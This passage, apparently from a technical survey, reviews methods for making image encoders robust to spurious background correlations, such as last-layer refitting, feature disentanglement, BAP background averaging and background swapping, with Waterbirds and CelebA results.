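*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed a repair that takes much less computation, which is to keep the encoder fixed and retrain only the last layer on a small dataset in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. For the bird detector, this means refitting the classifier to an equal number of images from each of the four subgroups.

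Refitting the classifier on balanced data can work very well on image-text encoders, but it can't recover information that the encoder has lost. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, applied it to SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds and raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 67.4% to 92.2%. All the encoders in Hamidieh and colleagues' table already had a classifier fitted to balanced data, yet their worst subgroup on Waterbirds scored only 48.3%.

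Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that refitting is less effective for self-supervised encoders than for supervised ones. That was true on four of their data sets, but on Waterbirds a supervised network trained on the same images did even worse, at 41.1%. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, which may be too few for either kind of network to learn much about birds from scratch.

Most of the effort goes into labelling, because each image in the small set needs both a class label and a label for the spurious feature, and every new task needs its own set. Penalising large weights can also help, since a classifier trained on so few images may otherwise fit chance patterns in the sample. One such penalty raised worst-subgroup accuracy on CelebA from 66.1% to 77.5% but made no difference on Waterbirds. The method fails when nobody can find any images from the rare subgroups.

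### Removing the background from a fixed representation

One can try to remove background information from the representation instead of teaching a classifier to ignore it. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Waterbirds with DINOv2 and two supervised networks, ResNet-50 and RegNetY.

They first tried to drop individual numbers from the representation. For each number, they computed a heatmap and used a mask of the bird to compare the heatmap's average strength on the bird and on the background. They kept the numbers whose heatmaps were strongest on the bird relative to the background. This helped the supervised networks but not DINOv2, whose numbers mostly seemed to mix bird and background.

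Mixing isn't a problem if a weighted sum can undo it. Suppose one number in the representation is b + d and another is b − d, where b stands for the bird and d for the darkness of the background. Deleting either number leaves a mixture, but half their sum is b.

To find such combinations, the researchers trained a linear autoencoder that splits the representation into three parts. One part has to predict the bird, one has to predict the background, and the third holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct the original representation. The training penalises statistical dependence between the bird and background parts. It samples each subgroup equally often because bird and background are otherwise correlated in the data. The researchers then fitted a classifier to the 20 leading principal components of the bird part.

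| Encoder | Original representation | Best numbers kept | Bird part only | Classifier fitted to balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 67.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 88.6% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

The figures are for the worst subgroup. The last column shows the result for an ordinary linear classifier trained on the full representation, with a training set of the usual size and equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. For ResNet-50 and DINOv2, removing the background came close to that result without new images. But DINOv2 with no repair did better than ResNet-50 with the best repair.

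The autoencoder needs a background label for every training image and at least a few mismatched images to repeat. Dropping individual numbers also needs masks. Someone who has all this could instead refit the classifier to the same rebalanced images, and Darbinyan and colleagues don't report whether their method does better than that. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a way to remove directions without any images, by splitting CLIP's weights into components and switching off those related to backgrounds. Someone still has to decide which components those are.

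### Separating objects from backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas looked for this kind of structure in image-text encoders. They pasted objects onto random backgrounds and compared the representation of each composite with the sum of the separate representations of the object and the background. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.66 for DINOv2. They conclude that image-text encoders largely represent a composite as the sum of its object and background. But they note that these encoders place all natural images within a narrow range of directions, which would raise the similarity even without such a structure.

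If a representation is roughly the object plus the background, averaging can remove most of the background. Zaazou and Thomas paste the same object onto K random backgrounds and average the results:

a ≈ v(object) + [v + … + v] / K

As K grows, the second term approaches the average of all backgrounds. This is the same for every object, so it can't help a classifier. The method, called BAP, then trains the encoder to give the object the representation *a* on any new background.

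They tested it with CLIP on Waterbirds and on a version with no mismatched training images. As a control, they trained the same encoder on the same composites with ordinary class labels. The table shows worst-subgroup accuracy.

| Method | 5% mismatched | None mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Last layer refitted to balanced data | 91.3% | Not tested |
| Control with composites and class labels | 82.7% | 71.4% |
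| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% |

When the training data include some mismatched images, BAP is no better than refitting, since the difference of 0.8 points is within the variation between runs. BAP does better when there are no mismatched images, because its composites supply the missing combinations. The test somewhat favours BAP, as the composites came from the same two photograph collections as Waterbirds. On real photographs, where all the training images of cars showed grass and all those of trucks showed water, worst-subgroup accuracy was 30 points higher with BAP than with the original CLIP. The composites for that test included no trucks, so the encoder had learned to rely less on the background even for vehicles absent from the composites.

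BAP needs no subgroup labels, but it requires objects already cut out from their backgrounds. Fifty cut-outs gave a result within 3% of that from about 5,000, provided each appeared on at least 16 backgrounds. Rough cut-outs also worked, although rectangular boxes lowered worst-subgroup accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%.

The method can't help when the spurious feature is part of the object, as gender is in photographs of faces. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) finds that CLIP's background patches matched the text prompt better than the bird patches did on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the face patches matched better than the background. Hiding the background would therefore leave the spurious feature in place on CelebA.

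Background swapping can also repair a single classifier. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) train a second network to separate objects from backgrounds, fill the holes left in the backgrounds, and recombine objects and backgrounds into new training images. People have to label the patches of only a few hundred images. They report that the method works even if the training data has no exceptions to the correlation between object and background.

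### Should one repair the encoder or each classifier?

Zhu and colleagues argue for repairing the encoder, because it will serve many tasks and nobody can list in advance the spurious correlations that will affect them. Darbinyan and colleagues favour repairing the classifier. They point out that methods for learning representations without spurious features haven't consistently beaten ordinary training, and that learning from scratch gives up the benefits of a pretrained encoder.

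Part of this disagreement arises because researchers study different encoders. Refitting fails on small encoders trained only on Waterbirds, but works on CLIP and DINOv2. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested a SimSiam encoder pretrained on ImageNet. Its worst-subgroup accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.3%, 31 points higher than when they trained SimSiam on Waterbirds alone. Pruning had added less than 4 points. If an encoder with broader training exists, switching to it may therefore be the best repair. ImageNet includes many photographs of birds, so the gain could be smaller for unusual images such as those from a new kind of microscope.

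The answer also depends on whether the feature is unwanted in every task. A hospital's stain rarely carries useful information about a patient, which is a reason to fine-tune a shared pathology encoder once for all tasks. But backgrounds are useful in some tasks. By design, BAP removes some of the encoder's ability to recognise them, which suits a bird detector but would harm an application that sorts photographs by habitat. Likewise, removing CLIP's text-responsive feature maps helps with trucks but may hurt recognition of shop signs.

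Repairing a shared encoder also affects classifiers that already work. Teams fitted these classifiers to the old representation, so every team has to refit and retest its own. Repairing classifiers one at a time avoids this, but each team then needs its own labelled images, and a team that doesn't know about the flaw won't look for them.

A team can often use a small experiment to determine whether refitting the classifier is enough for a particular task. The team trains a linear classifier on the frozen encoder's features, using balanced images, and measures worst-subgroup accuracy on other balanced images. If that accuracy is good, refitting is enough. If it stays close to chance even with more labelled images, the team needs a different encoder or a more flexible classifier.
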